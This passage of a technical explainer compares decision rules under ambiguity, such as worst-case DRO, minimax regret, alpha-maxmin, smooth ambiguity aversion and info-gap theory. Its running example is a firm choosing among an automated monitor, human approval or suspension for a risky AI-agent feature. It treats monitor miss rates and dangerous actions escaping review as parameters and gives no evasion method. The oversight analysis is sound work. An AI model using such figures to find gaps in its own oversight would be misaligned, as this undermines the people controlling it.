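Spending everything on damage limitation leaves 40% of the loss, compared with 20% if everything goes to prevention. But moving money from damage limitation to prevention raises the remaining loss at first, to a peak of 44% when t is about 0.29. Software that started below this point and took small improving steps would end up spending everything on damage limitation, leaving twice as much loss as necessary.

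For such problems, Rahimian and Mehrotra build an approximation from below and add constraints until the gap between the approximation and the best decision found is small enough. They prove that this takes a finite number of steps, assuming that a solver can handle the smaller non-convex problem at each step. On their largest pricing problems, with three products and 5,000 demand scenarios, the method took 23 to 24 minutes on average. A commercial solver given the whole problem at once did not finish any of them within an hour.

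### When modelling the dependence pays

Rahimian and Mehrotra also test whether a decision-dependent ambiguity set is worth the extra work by comparing it with a fixed one on two problems. In the first, a seller sets prices and stock levels for three products, and raising the price of one shifts demand to the others. In the second, a planner opens five of ten possible sites to serve 20 customers, and each site attracts its own demand. They use 25 training samples of 100 observations each and evaluate the resulting decisions on new data.

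The decision-dependent sets reduced average cost on new data by up to 11% in the pricing problem and up to 7% in the location problem. In the pricing problem, they also reduced "postdecision disappointment", the amount by which the actual cost exceeds the predicted cost, by up to 65%.

Problems with decision-dependent sets took longer to solve than those with fixed sets. The published figures are 2 to 25 times as long for medium and large pricing problems and 2 to 12 times as long for location problems. The location figure uses the same algorithm for both kinds of set, but the fixed-set problems ran much faster on the commercial solver. When each kind of problem was solved with its faster method, the decision-dependent problems took roughly 30 to 280 times as long. The longest took about two hours.

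The benefit generally grew as decisions had a stronger effect on average demand. In the pricing problem, their effect on the spread of demand mattered much less. The benefit could shrink when the sets were very wide, because both models then produced similarly cautious decisions.

For prevention safeguards, the calculation has to include the effect on the average number of incidents. If the firm used the same set of incident counts for every option, with a mean of up to 4.74 a year, each safeguard would add its price but appear to prevent nothing, so doing nothing would always come out cheapest.

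An important limitation of these tests is that Rahimian and Mehrotra generated the new data from the same formula their decision-dependent model used for the effect of decisions. The results therefore show how much it helps to know that formula, but an operator rarely knows a safeguard's effect so well.

### Decisions that change the evidence about them

Machine-learning researchers study a closely related problem called performative prediction, in which a deployed model changes the data that people later use to judge it. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a service that predicts light traffic on a route, which leads drivers to switch to it and makes the traffic heavier. The field dates from a 2020 paper by Juan Perdomo and colleagues, but economists were already discussing forecasts that change their own outcomes in the 1920s.

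The central concept is the distribution map, which gives the distribution of data that follows from each possible decision. It leads to two different ideas of a good decision:

- A stable decision is the best one for the data that it produces. Someone who looked only at those data would see no reason to change it.
- An optimal decision has the lowest expected loss of all, after allowing for how each decision changes the data.

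Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable decisions to echo chambers, because the data never challenge them even when a better decision exists.

A firm that reviews its safeguards every year could make the same mistake. Suppose its true baseline rate is three incidents a year, but each year it mistakes the recorded rate for the baseline. Ignoring chance variation, it records three incidents without safeguards and buys human approval. It then records 0.6 a year, concludes that the monitor would be cheaper, and switches. With the monitor it records 1.5 a year, a rate at which the monitor still looks cheapest, so it keeps it. The monitor is a stable choice, but at the true baseline rate it costs $3.5 million a year, compared with $2.7 million for human approval.

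If the true rate were seven a year, the firm would repeatedly suspend the feature, record no incidents and switch it back on. Dividing the recorded rate by the safeguard factor avoids both mistakes, provided the feature is running and the factor is correct.

Retraining a model repeatedly on the latest data resembles these annual reviews. Perdomo and colleagues found conditions under which it settles on a single stable model. Let ε measure how strongly the data change when the model changes, β how strongly the slope of the loss changes when the data change, and γ how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. If εβ ÷ γ is less than one, each round of retraining multiplies the maximum possible distance from the stable model by that ratio. At a ratio of 0.5, ten rounds reduce this distance by a factor of about 1,000. The result requires a continuous choice and a smooth, curved loss, so it does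 not guarantee that the firm's reviews will settle on one of its four options.

### Robust versions and their guarantees

The distribution map is usually an estimate. To allow for errors in it, *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction* (Xue and Sun, 2024) puts a ball KL(Q‖P̂) ≤ r around the estimated distribution for each decision, then chooses the decision with the lowest worst-case expected loss within its ball.

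They also derive limits on how much worse the chosen decision is than the true optimum. Without robustness, the limit depends on the largest error in the map over all possible decisions, including those nobody would choose. The robust method needs only the ball around the decision it selects to contain the truth. For small radii, its limit is then approximately

√(r × variance of the loss at the true optimum)

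with that variance taken from the estimated map.

The firm could use such balls with one radius for every option. If the nominal distribution is Poisson and the loss rises in a straight line, the worst distribution in the ball is also Poisson. Moving the mean from m to m′ uses up a divergence of

m′ × ln(m′ ÷ m) − m′ + m

Raising the mean from 1 to 4.74 with no safeguard requires a radius of about 3.64. The same radius raises the mean to about 3.41 with the monitor and 2.35 with human approval, and leaves it at zero under suspension. The worst-case costs are $7.3 million for the monitor, $6.2 million for human approval and $4.0 million for suspension, so the firm would again suspend the feature. Unlike the Wasserstein ball with a fixed radius, this ball treats a switched-off feature correctly. But its upper limits on the safeguard factors, about 0.72 and 0.50, come from the radius rather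 than from the firm's tests.

Xue and Sun tested their method on credit scoring, in a simulation where applicants change three of their nine recorded features to get a better score. The lender's model assumed one strength of response, while the true strength varied around it. The robust model could do better in the worst case, especially when the true response might be far from the assumed one. In a second experiment, where the ordinary model's assumed response was exactly right, robustness made the results worse. To avoid a needlessly large radius, Xue and Sun list the responses they want to guard against and find the smallest radius that covers all of them at the resulting decision.

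In *Distributionally Robust Performative Optimization*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2024) make repeated retraining robust instead. Each round bases the ambiguity set on the previous decision and holds it fixed, so the software solves a series of convex problems. When robustness is equivalent to adding a penalty with curvature ρ to the loss, the ratio that governs convergence falls from εβ ÷ γ to εβ ÷ (γ + ρ), so retraining can converge where it otherwise might not.

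The process leads to a robust stable decision, which may not be the robust optimal one. Under the same conditions, its worst-case expected loss exceeds the optimum by at most

2ε²L² ÷ (γ + ρ)

where L is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the data. Halving the response to decisions cuts this limit to a quarter. Jia and colleagues also used credit data, with 200 training examples and 50 trials. The robust method showed little advantage when applicants responded weakly and consistently did better when they responded strongly. When the response was too strong, retraining did not converge at all.

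For an operator choosing safeguards, a stable decision could be much worse than an optimal one. The formula ensures a small gap between the two only when decisions have little effect on the data, and a safeguard that stops 80% of incidents has a very large effect.

### Guarantees for a safeguard chosen from the same data

If a single fixed ambiguity set contains the true distribution, its worst-case costs are valid upper limits for every option, including whichever one the operator selects. Separate sets for each safeguard don't give this guarantee, because the operator tends to choose the safeguard with the luckiest test results. Even if each set has at least a 95% chance of containing the true distribution, the chosen safeguard's set may have a lower chance.

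Suppose the firm compares ten monitors that cost the same and all have a true miss rate of 0.5. It tests each on 20 planted actions, calculates an exact 95% upper limit for each miss rate, and buys the monitor with the lowest limit. A monitor's limit is below the true rate only if it misses five or fewer actions, which happens about 2% of the time. But if the tests are independent, the lowest of the ten limits is below the true rate about 19% of the time.

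Fang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes*, deal with this by making the guarantee hold for all feasible decisions at once. Their ambiguity set contains distributions whose expected loss exceeds the estimate from the data by no more than a chosen margin, whichever decision the operator makes. The margin has to cover the whole range of decisions, but it still shrinks roughly in proportion to the inverse square root of the number of observations, however many quantities are uncertain.

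If the list of safeguards is short, the operator can divide the permitted chance of error among the limits. With ten monitors and a total of 5%, each limit is allowed a 0.5% chance of being too low. The firm's main comparison uses three estimated limits, one for the baseline rate and one for each of the two uncertain factors. Giving each a third of the 5% raises the rate limit from 4.74 to about 6.05 and widens the ranges from the tests. Suspension is still the best choice because its cost doesn't depend on any of these estimates.

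Another solution is to test the selected safeguard again. A limit based only on new planted actions keeps its usual guarantee, because those results did not affect the selection. It also provides coverage at the selected decision, which Xue and Sun's result requires. The operator must commit in advance to using the new result, even if it is disappointing.

### What to report with the choice

To judge the recommendation to suspend the feature, at a worst-case cost of $4 million, the firm's managers also need the worst-case distribution for each rejected option. For human approval, that distribution has a baseline rate of 4.74 incidents a year, and 40% of them get through despite the approval step, which leaves an average of 1.9 a year.

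The managers can then ask how plausible this worst case is. At a baseline rate of 4.74, the firm had a 5% chance of a first year as good as the one it had. If reviewers miss 32% of dangerous actions, the firm also had a 5% chance of a test result as good as the one it got. The two results are independent, so the chance of both under these assumptions was 1 in 400. The worst case also requires 10% of work to escape review.

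A likelihood set could exclude combinations in which the rate and the miss rate are both extreme. If it still allows the rate to reach 4.74 when the miss rate is at its best estimate, the worst-case cost of human approval falls from $5.3 million to about $4.3 million, which is still more than suspension costs. Without the allowance for escaped work, it falls to about $3.6 million, which is less than suspension costs. The managers should therefore examine that allowance most closely.

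The report should also give each option's expected cost at the best estimate, so that managers can see how much protection against the worst case adds to it. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization Is a Multi-Objective Problem*, describe DRO as a trade-off between expected cost under the nominal distribution and sensitivity to errors in that distribution. They recommend plotting one against the other for different radii and choosing the radius from the curve, because a conventional confidence level such as 95% won't necessarily give a radius that leads to good decisions.

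The firm can draw a similar curve using worst-case cost in place of sensitivity. It can rule out doing nothing, because the monitor costs less both at the best estimate and in the worst case. Moving from the monitor to human approval adds $0.4 million to the best-estimate cost and cuts the worst-case cost by $2.8 million. Moving from human approval to suspension adds $2.1 million to the best-estimate cost and cuts the worst-case cost by $1.3 million. Under the worst-case rule, the firm still chooses suspension, but a manager who saw these figures might reasonably hesitate.

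Finally, the report should give the radius at which the preferred safeguard changes. The firm can start from its best estimates, widen all its ranges together toward their upper limits, and define the radius as the fraction of that distance covered.

| Share of the full range | Highest baseline rate | Nothing more ($ million) | Monitor ($ million) | Human approval ($ million) | Suspension ($ million) | Choice |
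|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 4.0 | Monitor |
| 10% | 1.37 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 4.0 | Monitor |
| 25% | 1.94 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 4.0 | Human approval |
| 50% | 2.87 | 5.7 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 4.0 | Human approval |
| 75% | 3.81 | 7.6 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 4.0 | Suspension |
| 100% | 4.74 | 9.5 | 8.1 | 5.3 | 4.0 | Suspension |

The choice changes from the monitor to human approval at about 16% and from human approval to suspension at about 71%. The firm has to calculate these points directly, because sensitivity near the best estimate can be misleading for wide ranges. Gotoh and colleagues define sensitivity as the rate at which the worst-case cost rises as the set begins to grow. For human approval, extending that initial rate to the full range would give a worst-case cost of $3.8 million, which is less than the cost of suspension. The actual worst-case cost is $5.3 million,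 because errors in the baseline rate and the safeguard factor multiply.

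## Making the same choice under other decision rules

Under the worst-case rule, the firm suspends the risky feature, which costs $4.0 million a year. Under most other rules, it chooses human approval instead, at least for moderate settings, even though the costs are the same and the evidence is much the same.

The rules can lead to different choices because no option dominates another. One option dominates another if it costs no more in every possible case and less in at least one. Manski (2026) writes in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* that decision theorists agree on rejecting dominated options, and that the hard part is choosing among the rest. For the firm, each possible case is a combination of the baseline rate, the monitor's safeguard factor and human approval's safeguard factor. Decision theorists call such a combination a state of nature, written s.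 Doing nothing is cheapest at a baseline rate of 0.05 incidents a year. At 4.74 a year, the monitor, human approval and suspension are each cheapest for some combination of safeguard factors within the firm's ranges.

### Expected loss under a single prior

A Bayesian decision-maker puts a probability distribution π on the states and chooses the option with the lowest average cost:

minimise over x: E_π[cost(x, s)]

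Here cost(x, s) is the expected annual cost of option x in state s. If the firm's beliefs about the baseline rate and the safeguard factors are independent, the expected cost depends only on their averages. With average factors of 0.5 and 0.2, the two posterior distributions from the firm's first year lead to different answers.

| Prior | Average baseline rate | Nothing more ($ million) | Monitor ($ million) | Human approval ($ million) | Suspension ($ million) | Choice |
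|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 4.0 | Monitor |
| Flat | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 4.0 | Human approval |

This rule does not account for ambiguity separately. The firm with the flat prior would make the same choice as a firm that knew its rate was exactly two a year, even though the first firm still sees a 5% chance that its rate is above 4.74.

The rule needs a complete prior, and there may be no agreed way to get one. In *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* (2011), Gilboa and Marinacci entered one patient's details into five online calculators for heart disease and got estimates of his ten-year risk ranging from 25% to 53%. Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if they had a single probability distribution. But as Gilboa and Marinacci point out, the axioms do not specify which one it should be.

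### Minimax regret

Regret is the cost of an option minus the cost of the option that would have been best had the truth been known. The minimax-regret rule, which *Learning Against Nature* (2026) traces to Savage in 1951, keeps the largest possible regret as small as it can:

minimise over x: the maximum over s of [cost(x, s) − minimum over y of cost(y, s)]

The firm needs only the ranges it already has. It looks for the state that makes each option most regrettable.

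| Option | Maximum regret ($ million) | State in which it occurs | Best option in that state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: nothing more | 7.04 | 4.74 incidents a year, and human approval lets 10% through | Human approval |
| B: automated monitor | 5.64 | The same, and the monitor lets 80% through | Human approval |
| C: human approval | 1.95 | 4.74 incidents a year, human approval lets 40% through and the monitor 30% | Monitor |
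| D: suspend the feature | 3.90 | 0.05 incidents a year | Nothing more |

The firm therefore chooses human approval. Suspension has the lowest worst-case cost, but if the agents are nearly harmless, the firm would give up $4 million of business to prevent about $0.1 million of expected losses. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) interprets worst-case regret as the most compensation a policymaker might have to pay for choosing the wrong policy.

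*Distributionally Robust Regret Optimal Control Under Moment-Based Ambiguity Sets* (2025) notes that minimising regret can be less conservative than minimising worst-case cost, but may raise the worst-case cost. For the firm, minimising regret raises the worst-case cost from $4.0 million to $5.3 million.

Maximum regret also depends on which options are on the list. Removing the monitor would lower human approval's maximum regret from $1.95 million to $1.44 million, even though human approval itself would be unchanged.

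Manski shows that a planner who can divide people between two treatments may reduce maximum regret by using both. Suppose the firm could suspend the feature for some clients and require human approval for the others, with all costs in proportion to the number of clients. Human approval costs at most $1.30 million more than suspension, and suspension costs at most $2.49 million more than human approval. Manski's formula gives the share of clients to suspend:

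1.30 ÷ (1.30 + 2.49) = 0.34

If the firm had only these two options, it could cut its maximum regret to $0.85 million by suspending the feature for 34% of clients. Under the worst-case rule, it would still suspend the feature for everyone.

All these figures measure ex ante regret, relative to a firm that knew the rate and the factors but not the outcome. *Distributionally Robust Regret Minimization* (2024) uses ex post regret, relative to someone who also knew the outcome. At a baseline rate of one incident a year, with the factors at their best estimates, the monitor has no ex ante regret. Its ex post regret averages about $0.3 million, because a firm that knew how many incidents were coming would buy nothing before a quiet year and human approval before a bad one. Minimising the worst-case expected value of ex post regret is DRO with regret in place of the loss.

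### Weighting the worst case against something better

The alpha-maxmin rule gives a weight α to the worst case and the rest to the best case:

minimise over x: α × worst-case cost + (1 − α) × best-case cost

The α-maxmin rule generalises a rule that Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1951. *Differentiating ambiguity and ambiguity attitude* (Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci, 2004) derives the generalised rule from axioms. Setting α to 1 gives the worst-case rule.

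| Option | Best case ($ million) | Worst case ($ million) | Equal weights ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: nothing more | 0.10 | 9.49 | 4.80 |
| B: automated monitor | 0.53 | 8.09 | 4.31 |
| C: human approval | 1.51 | 5.30 | 3.40 |
| D: suspend the feature | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

The firm chooses no safeguard if α is below about 0.23, the monitor from there to 0.26, human approval from 0.26 to 0.66, and suspension of the feature above 0.66. The monitor is the best choice at the firm's point estimates, but here it is best only in a narrow band of α because the rule uses only the two ends of each range.

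Tsang and Shehadeh, in *On the Trade-Off Between Distributional Belief and Ambiguity*, use the nominal distribution in place of the best case. Their ambiguity set contains every mixture

(1 − θ) × P̂ + θ × Q

where P̂ is the nominal distribution, Q is any distribution in the original ambiguity set, and θ is between 0 and 1. This resembles a contamination set, except that Q cannot be completely arbitrary. The worst-case cost over the mixtures is (1 − θ) times the nominal cost plus θ times the original worst-case cost. With a θ of 0 the firm minimises nominal expected loss, and with a θ of 1 it is back at the worst-case rule. It buys the monitor below a θ of about 0.13 and human approval from there to 0.62, and it suspends the feature above that.

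### Charging a penalty for implausible distributions

An ambiguity set has a hard edge: a distribution just inside it counts fully, and one just outside counts for nothing. Variational preferences replace the edge with a penalty that can grow gradually as distributions become less plausible:

minimise over x: the maximum over Q of {E_Q[ℓ(x, Z)] − penalty(Q)}

*Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences* (Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini, 2006) showed that this form includes the worst-case rule, for which the penalty is zero inside the ambiguity set and infinite outside it. It also includes the multiplier preferences of Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent, for which the penalty is β × KL(Q‖P̂). To use multiplier preferences, the firm needs a nominal distribution P̂ and a value for β, the penalty in $ million per unit of divergence.

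If the nominal distribution is Poisson, with an average of m incidents getting past the safeguard each year, the penalised worst-case cost is

price + β × m × (e^(2 ÷ β) − 1)

With a baseline rate of one, the factors at their best estimates and β at 1, the costs are $6.4 million for doing nothing, $3.7 million for the monitor, $2.8 million for human approval and $4.0 million for suspension, so the firm chooses human approval. It chooses the monitor if β is above about 2.1 and suspends the feature if β is below about 0.67. As β grows, the rule penalizes departures from the nominal distribution more heavily and approaches ordinary expected loss.

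This calculation is closely related to DRO with a KL ball. In the dual formula for the ball, software computes the penalty on divergence that fits the radius. Here the firm fixes the penalty, so the radius varies by option. With β at 1, the worst-case distribution has a KL divergence of 8.4 from the nominal one if the firm does nothing, but only 1.7 with human approval.

### Smooth ambiguity aversion

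A firm may think that some of its candidate rates are more likely than others, yet not trust those probabilities enough to average over them in the Bayesian way. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, proposed a rule for this case. The decision-maker calculates the expected cost under each candidate distribution, transforms it with a function φ that magnifies high costs, and averages the results:

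minimise over x: E_μ[φ(expected cost of x under P)]

Here μ gives the probability that each distribution P is the right one. The curvature of φ measures aversion to ambiguity, and a linear φ gives Bayesian expected loss. Klibanoff and colleagues give the example of a manager whose experts disagree and who has some belief about how credible each one is.

Suppose one expert puts the firm's baseline rate at 0.4 incidents a year and another puts it at 3.4. The firm thinks that the first has an 80% chance of being right, so its average is still one a year. It uses an exponential φ with a penalty a of 1 per $ million, which Klibanoff and colleagues describe as the case of constant ambiguity aversion. The certainty equivalent is the known expected cost that the firm would consider just as bad:

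certainty equivalent = (1 ÷ a) × ln[0.8 × e^(a × cost at 0.4) + 0.2 × e^(a × cost at 3.4)]

| Option | Cost at 0.4 a year ($ million) | Cost at 3.4 a year ($ million) | Average ($ million) | Certainty equivalent ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: nothing more | 0.80 | 6.80 | 2.00 | 5.20 |
| B: automated monitor | 0.90 | 3.90 | 1.50 | 2.47 |
| C: human approval | 1.66 | 2.86 | 1.90 | 2.04 |
| D: suspend the feature | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

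The firm buys human approval, whose cost varies much less between the two rates than the monitor's. A firm neutral towards ambiguity would buy the monitor. The choice switches from the monitor to human approval at a penalty of about 0.51.

In *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory*, Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho (2025) explain that the exponential version gives the same result as a worst case in which an opponent changes the probabilities of the candidate distributions, subject to a penalty of β × KL for each change, where β = 1/a. For human approval, the opponent raises the probability of the high rate from 20% to 45%. This raises the expected cost to $2.20 million, and subtracting the $0.16 million penalty gives the certainty equivalent of $2.04 million. For doing nothing, where the high rate does far more damage, the opponent raises its probability to 99%.

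As a grows without limit, the charge disappears and the rule becomes the worst-case rule over the candidates. With these two rates and fixed factors, the choice is then human approval, at $2.86 million. Suspension is never chosen because the example leaves out rates above 3.4 and uncertainty about the factors.

The tail of μ can greatly affect the results. If the firm replaced the two experts' rates with its Jeffreys posterior and kept the penalty at 1, the certainty equivalents of doing nothing and of the monitor would both be infinite, because the exponential function grows faster than the posterior's tail shrinks. The certainty equivalent of human approval would be about $2.27 million.

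### A Bayesian version without a Poisson model

The firm has assumed so far that incidents follow a Poisson distribution, or started from one. Bariletto and Ho (2024), in *Bayesian Nonparametrics Meets Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization*, avoid choosing a family of distributions by using a Dirichlet process, which is a prior over whole distributions. It has two inputs: a prior guess at the distribution, and a weight w that states how many observations the guess is worth. After n observations, the average distribution is

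[n ÷ (n + w)] × observed distribution + [w ÷ (n + w)] × prior guess

Suppose the firm's prior guess has an average of two incidents a year and is worth six months of data. After 12 months with one incident, the average rate is

(12 ÷ 18) × 1 + (6 ÷ 18) × 2 = 1.33 incidents a year

After 12 months with no incidents, it would be 0.67. Incidents still have a positive probability after a clean record, whereas every distribution in the ball KL(Q‖P̂) ≤ r around the observed data gives them zero probability. But the positive probability comes entirely from the prior guess. A neutral firm would buy the monitor in either case.

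Bariletto and Ho add ambiguity aversion by applying a curved φ to the expected loss under each distribution and averaging the results over the Dirichlet process posterior. They call this a form of DRO. If φ is exponential with parameter β, the rule is again a worst case with a KL penalty, measured relative to the posterior. A very large β gives the neutral Bayesian rule. As β approaches zero, the rule becomes a worst case over every distribution the posterior allows. A Dirichlet process allows practically any distribution over the outcomes in the data and the prior guess, so the rule then compares options by their largest possible losses.

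Their theory assumes a ceiling on losses, so the firm would need one here too. They also prove that, for any given option, the criterion approaches φ of the true expected loss as data accumulate. Ambiguity aversion then stops affecting the choice, because φ preserves the order of expected losses.

### Limiting the damage in a bad year

Every rule so far compares expected annual costs, with or without an adjustment for ambiguity. A firm that could not survive three incidents in one year may want to limit the chance of such a year directly:

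minimise expected cost, subject to P(three or more incidents) ≤ 1%

At a baseline rate of one, with the factors at their best estimates, the chance is 8.0% if the firm does nothing, 1.4% with the monitor, 0.1% with human approval and zero under suspension. The limit rules out the first two, and human approval is cheaper than suspension.

This chance constraint needs a distribution and two numbers, the size of the disaster and the chance the firm will tolerate. It does not deal with ambiguity by itself. Human approval meets the limit only if the baseline rate is below about 2.2 a year. If the firm required a safeguard to meet the limit at every rate up to 4.74, only suspension would qualify.

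Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average cost over the costliest fraction p of years. Under this rule, the firm minimises CVaR instead of the average cost over all years. With the same baseline rate of one, the results depend on p.

| Share of years | Nothing more ($ million) | Monitor ($ million) | Human approval ($ million) | Suspension ($ million) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% | 6.1 | 4.6 | 3.9 | 4.0 | Human approval |
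| Worst 5% | 6.9 | 5.2 | 4.2 | 4.0 | Suspension |

CVaR is mathematically a worst-case expected loss. For the worst 5% of years, the ambiguity set contains every distribution that can be made by trimming up to 95% of the probability from the firm's own distribution. The firm uses CVaR for a different reason, to guard against bad luck under a distribution it trusts. *Distributionally Robust Regret Minimization* describes earlier work that combines the two approaches by minimising the worst-case CVaR of ex post regret.

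### Starting from a target cost

A manager may find it easier to state an acceptable cost, such as $3 million a year, than to choose the size of an ambiguity set. The firm can then look for the option that would most reliably keep costs within that limit.

Robust satisficing, which *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing* (2024) credits to a 2023 paper by Long and colleagues, takes the target τ as its input. It allows the expected cost to exceed the target when the true distribution differs from the nominal one, but keeps the overrun per unit of distance as small as possible:

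minimise k, subject to E_Q[ℓ(x, Z)] ≤ τ + k × distance(Q, P̂) for every Q

*Robust Bayesian Satisficing* (2023) defines an option's fragility as the smallest k that works for it. The option must also meet the target under the nominal distribution, where the distance is zero.

Suppose the firm measures Wasserstein distance in baseline incidents a year and keeps the factors at their best estimates. The fragility of each option that meets the target is then its cost per extra incident. With a target of $3 million, all the options except suspension qualify, and human approval has the lowest fragility, at $0.4 million per incident. With a target from $1.5 million up to $1.9 million, the firm would choose the monitor. With a target of $4.0 million or more, suspension qualifies and its fragility is zero. This agrees with a general result in *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making*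 (2026) for a related method, where fragility falls to zero once the target reaches the lowest achievable worst-case cost.

Info-gap theory, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed, turns the worst-case calculation round in a different way. The firm widens its ranges gradually from the best estimates and records how far it can go before an option's worst-case cost exceeds the target. It chooses the option that tolerates the most widening:

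maximise over x: the largest h for which the worst-case cost of x within h is at most τ

Let h be how far the true values may lie from the firm's best estimates, as a share of the distance to its upper limits. Info-gap theory sets a target cost and finds the largest h at which each option still meets it, whereas the worst-case rule sets h and finds each option's worst-case cost. Both use the same worst-case costs for any given h. With a target of $3 million, doing nothing meets the target up to an h of 13%, the monitor up to 30% and human approval up to 43%, while suspension exceeds it even at the best estimates. Under info-gap theory, the firm buys human approval for any target from about $2.2 million to $4.0 million, and the monitor for lower targets down to $1.5 million.

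### Testing options against many scenarios

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed robust decision making, which starts with a set of scenarios and a standard for failure instead of a formula. The analyst tests each option under many combinations of assumptions, identifies the conditions in which it fails, and revises the options to address those failures. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) describes the method's use in climate economics, where researchers often cannot assign probabilities to competing models and may compare policies by worst case or maximum regret.

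A small version for the firm might use baseline rates of 0.25, 1, 2, 3 and 4.74 a year. For each safeguard, it would combine each rate with the bottom, best estimate and top of the factor's range, which makes 15 scenarios. If failure means an expected cost above $3 million, doing nothing passes in 6 of the 15 scenarios, the monitor in 9, human approval in 11 and suspension in none.

Three of human approval's four failures occur when reviewers let 40% of incidents through and the baseline rate is two or more. The fourth occurs at a baseline rate of 4.74 with the factor at its best estimate. The firm could therefore start with human approval and look for ways to keep risky work from escaping review. The counts are not probabilities, because adding low-rate scenarios would raise the pass rate of the first three options without any new evidence.

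### Which rules share a foundation

Several of these rules come from relaxing expected-loss theory's independence axiom, under which mixing two options with the same third option should not reverse someone's preference between them. Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho explain that a person who dislikes ambiguity may violate this axiom because a mixture can hedge against it. Theories of ambiguity aversion instead assume that someone who is indifferent between two options finds a mixture of them at least as good. If the firm were indifferent between the monitor and human approval, it would be at least as willing to use each for half its clients, which would keep one weak safeguard from affecting all of them.

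The worst-case rule, variational preferences and smooth ambiguity aversion all satisfy this second axiom. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) credits Simone Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues with giving all three a single representation in 2011. Alpha-maxmin can violate the axiom when α is below 1, because weight on the best case can make an unhedged bet more attractive.

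Minimax regret applies the worst-case rule to regrets instead of costs. An option's regret in a given state is its cost minus the lowest achievable cost in that state. The two rules always choose the same option if the lowest achievable cost is the same in every state. For the firm, that cost ranges from $0.10 million, when the agents are nearly harmless, to $4.0 million, when the agents are dangerous and both safeguards are weak. Subtracting these different amounts changes the firm's choice from suspension to human approval.

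| Rule | What the firm must supply | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case rule | A range for the baseline rate and each safeguard factor | Suspension |
| Bayesian expected loss | A complete prior | Monitor with the Jeffreys prior, human approval with the flat prior |
| Minimax regret | The same ranges and a full list of options | Human approval |
| Alpha-maxmin | The same ranges and a weight α on the worst case | Nothing more below 0.23, monitor to 0.26, human approval to 0.66, suspension above |
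| Mixture of nominal and worst case | A nominal distribution, the same ranges and a weight θ | Monitor below 0.13, human approval to 0.62, suspension above |
| Variational preferences with a KL penalty | A nominal distribution and a price β for divergence | Suspension below 0.67, human approval to 2.1, monitor above |
| Smooth ambiguity aversion | Candidate rates, their probabilities and a penalty | Human approval at a penalty of 1, monitor if neutral |
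| Limit on the chance of a bad year | A distribution, a definition of a bad year and a tolerable chance | Human approval with a 1% limit on three or more incidents |
| Conditional value-at-risk | A distribution and the share of bad years to average | Human approval for the worst 10%, suspension for the worst 5% |
| Robust satisficing | A nominal distribution, a measure of distance and a target cost | Monitor from $1.5 million, human approval from $1.9 million, suspension from $4.0 million |
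| Info-gap theory | Best estimates, a way to widen them and a target cost | Monitor from $1.5 million, human approval from $2.2 million, suspension from $4.0 million |
| Robust decision making | A set of scenarios and a standard for failure | Human approval as a starting point, with failure set at $3 million |

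## Deciding which rule to rely on

The firm suspends the feature under the worst-case rule and usually pays for human approval under the others. To choose between the rules, it can compare their axioms, the conditions that sensible preferences ought to meet, and how well they perform when data are sparse.

### The axioms behind the worst-case rule

Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the worst-case rule in 1989 from six axioms, which in plain words are:

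1. The decision-maker can compare any two options, and the comparisons never go round in a circle.
2. A small enough change to an option does not reverse a clear preference.
3. An option that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall.
4. The decision-maker prefers some options to others.
5. Mixing two options with the same certain outcome does not reverse the preference between them.
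6. Someone who is indifferent between two options finds a mixture of them at least as good as either.

The first four axioms also belong to ordinary expected-loss theory. The fifth replaces the independence axiom, which applies the same requirement to mixtures with any third option, certain or uncertain. Anyone whose preferences satisfy all six axioms chooses as if they held a set of probability distributions and judged each option by the one that is worst for that option.

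*The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) describes a version of Ellsberg's experiment that illustrates what the weaker axiom permits. An urn holds 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the other 80 are red or yellow in unknown proportion. With a $10 prize, a bet on black has a worst-case expected value of $3.33, while a bet on red has a worst-case expected value of zero because there may be no red balls.

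If a coin toss now decides whether each bet stands or becomes a bet on yellow, the black bet's worst case falls to $1.67. The red bet's rises to $3.33, because red and yellow balls always total 80, so the preference reverses. This reversal violates independence, but the fifth axiom allows it because a bet on yellow has an uncertain payoff. A defender of the rule would say the reversal is reasonable because a bet on yellow hedges the red bet but not the black one.

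The axioms don't specify which distributions belong in the set, just as Savage's don't specify which prior to use. Nehring (2009) adds in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity* that such theorems redescribe behaviour without explaining it. So the axioms may support judging options by their worst case, but they don't justify 4.74 incidents a year as the highest rate the firm considers.

### Optimism in small samples

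The statistical argument for the worst-case rule starts from a common mistake, treating an observed incident count as the true rate. Suppose the firm's true baseline rate is one incident a year and the safeguard factors equal their best estimates. If the firm picks the cheapest option based on one year's count, it buys nothing if it saw no incidents, buys the monitor if it saw one, adds human approval if it saw two to six, and suspends the feature if it saw seven or more.

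The firm expects the option it picks to cost $1.20 million a year, averaged over all possible first years. The actual average is $1.79 million, and even the best option, the monitor, costs $1.50 million. The estimate for each option is right on average, but the firm picks the option with the lowest estimate, and that estimate is more likely than the others to be too low. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

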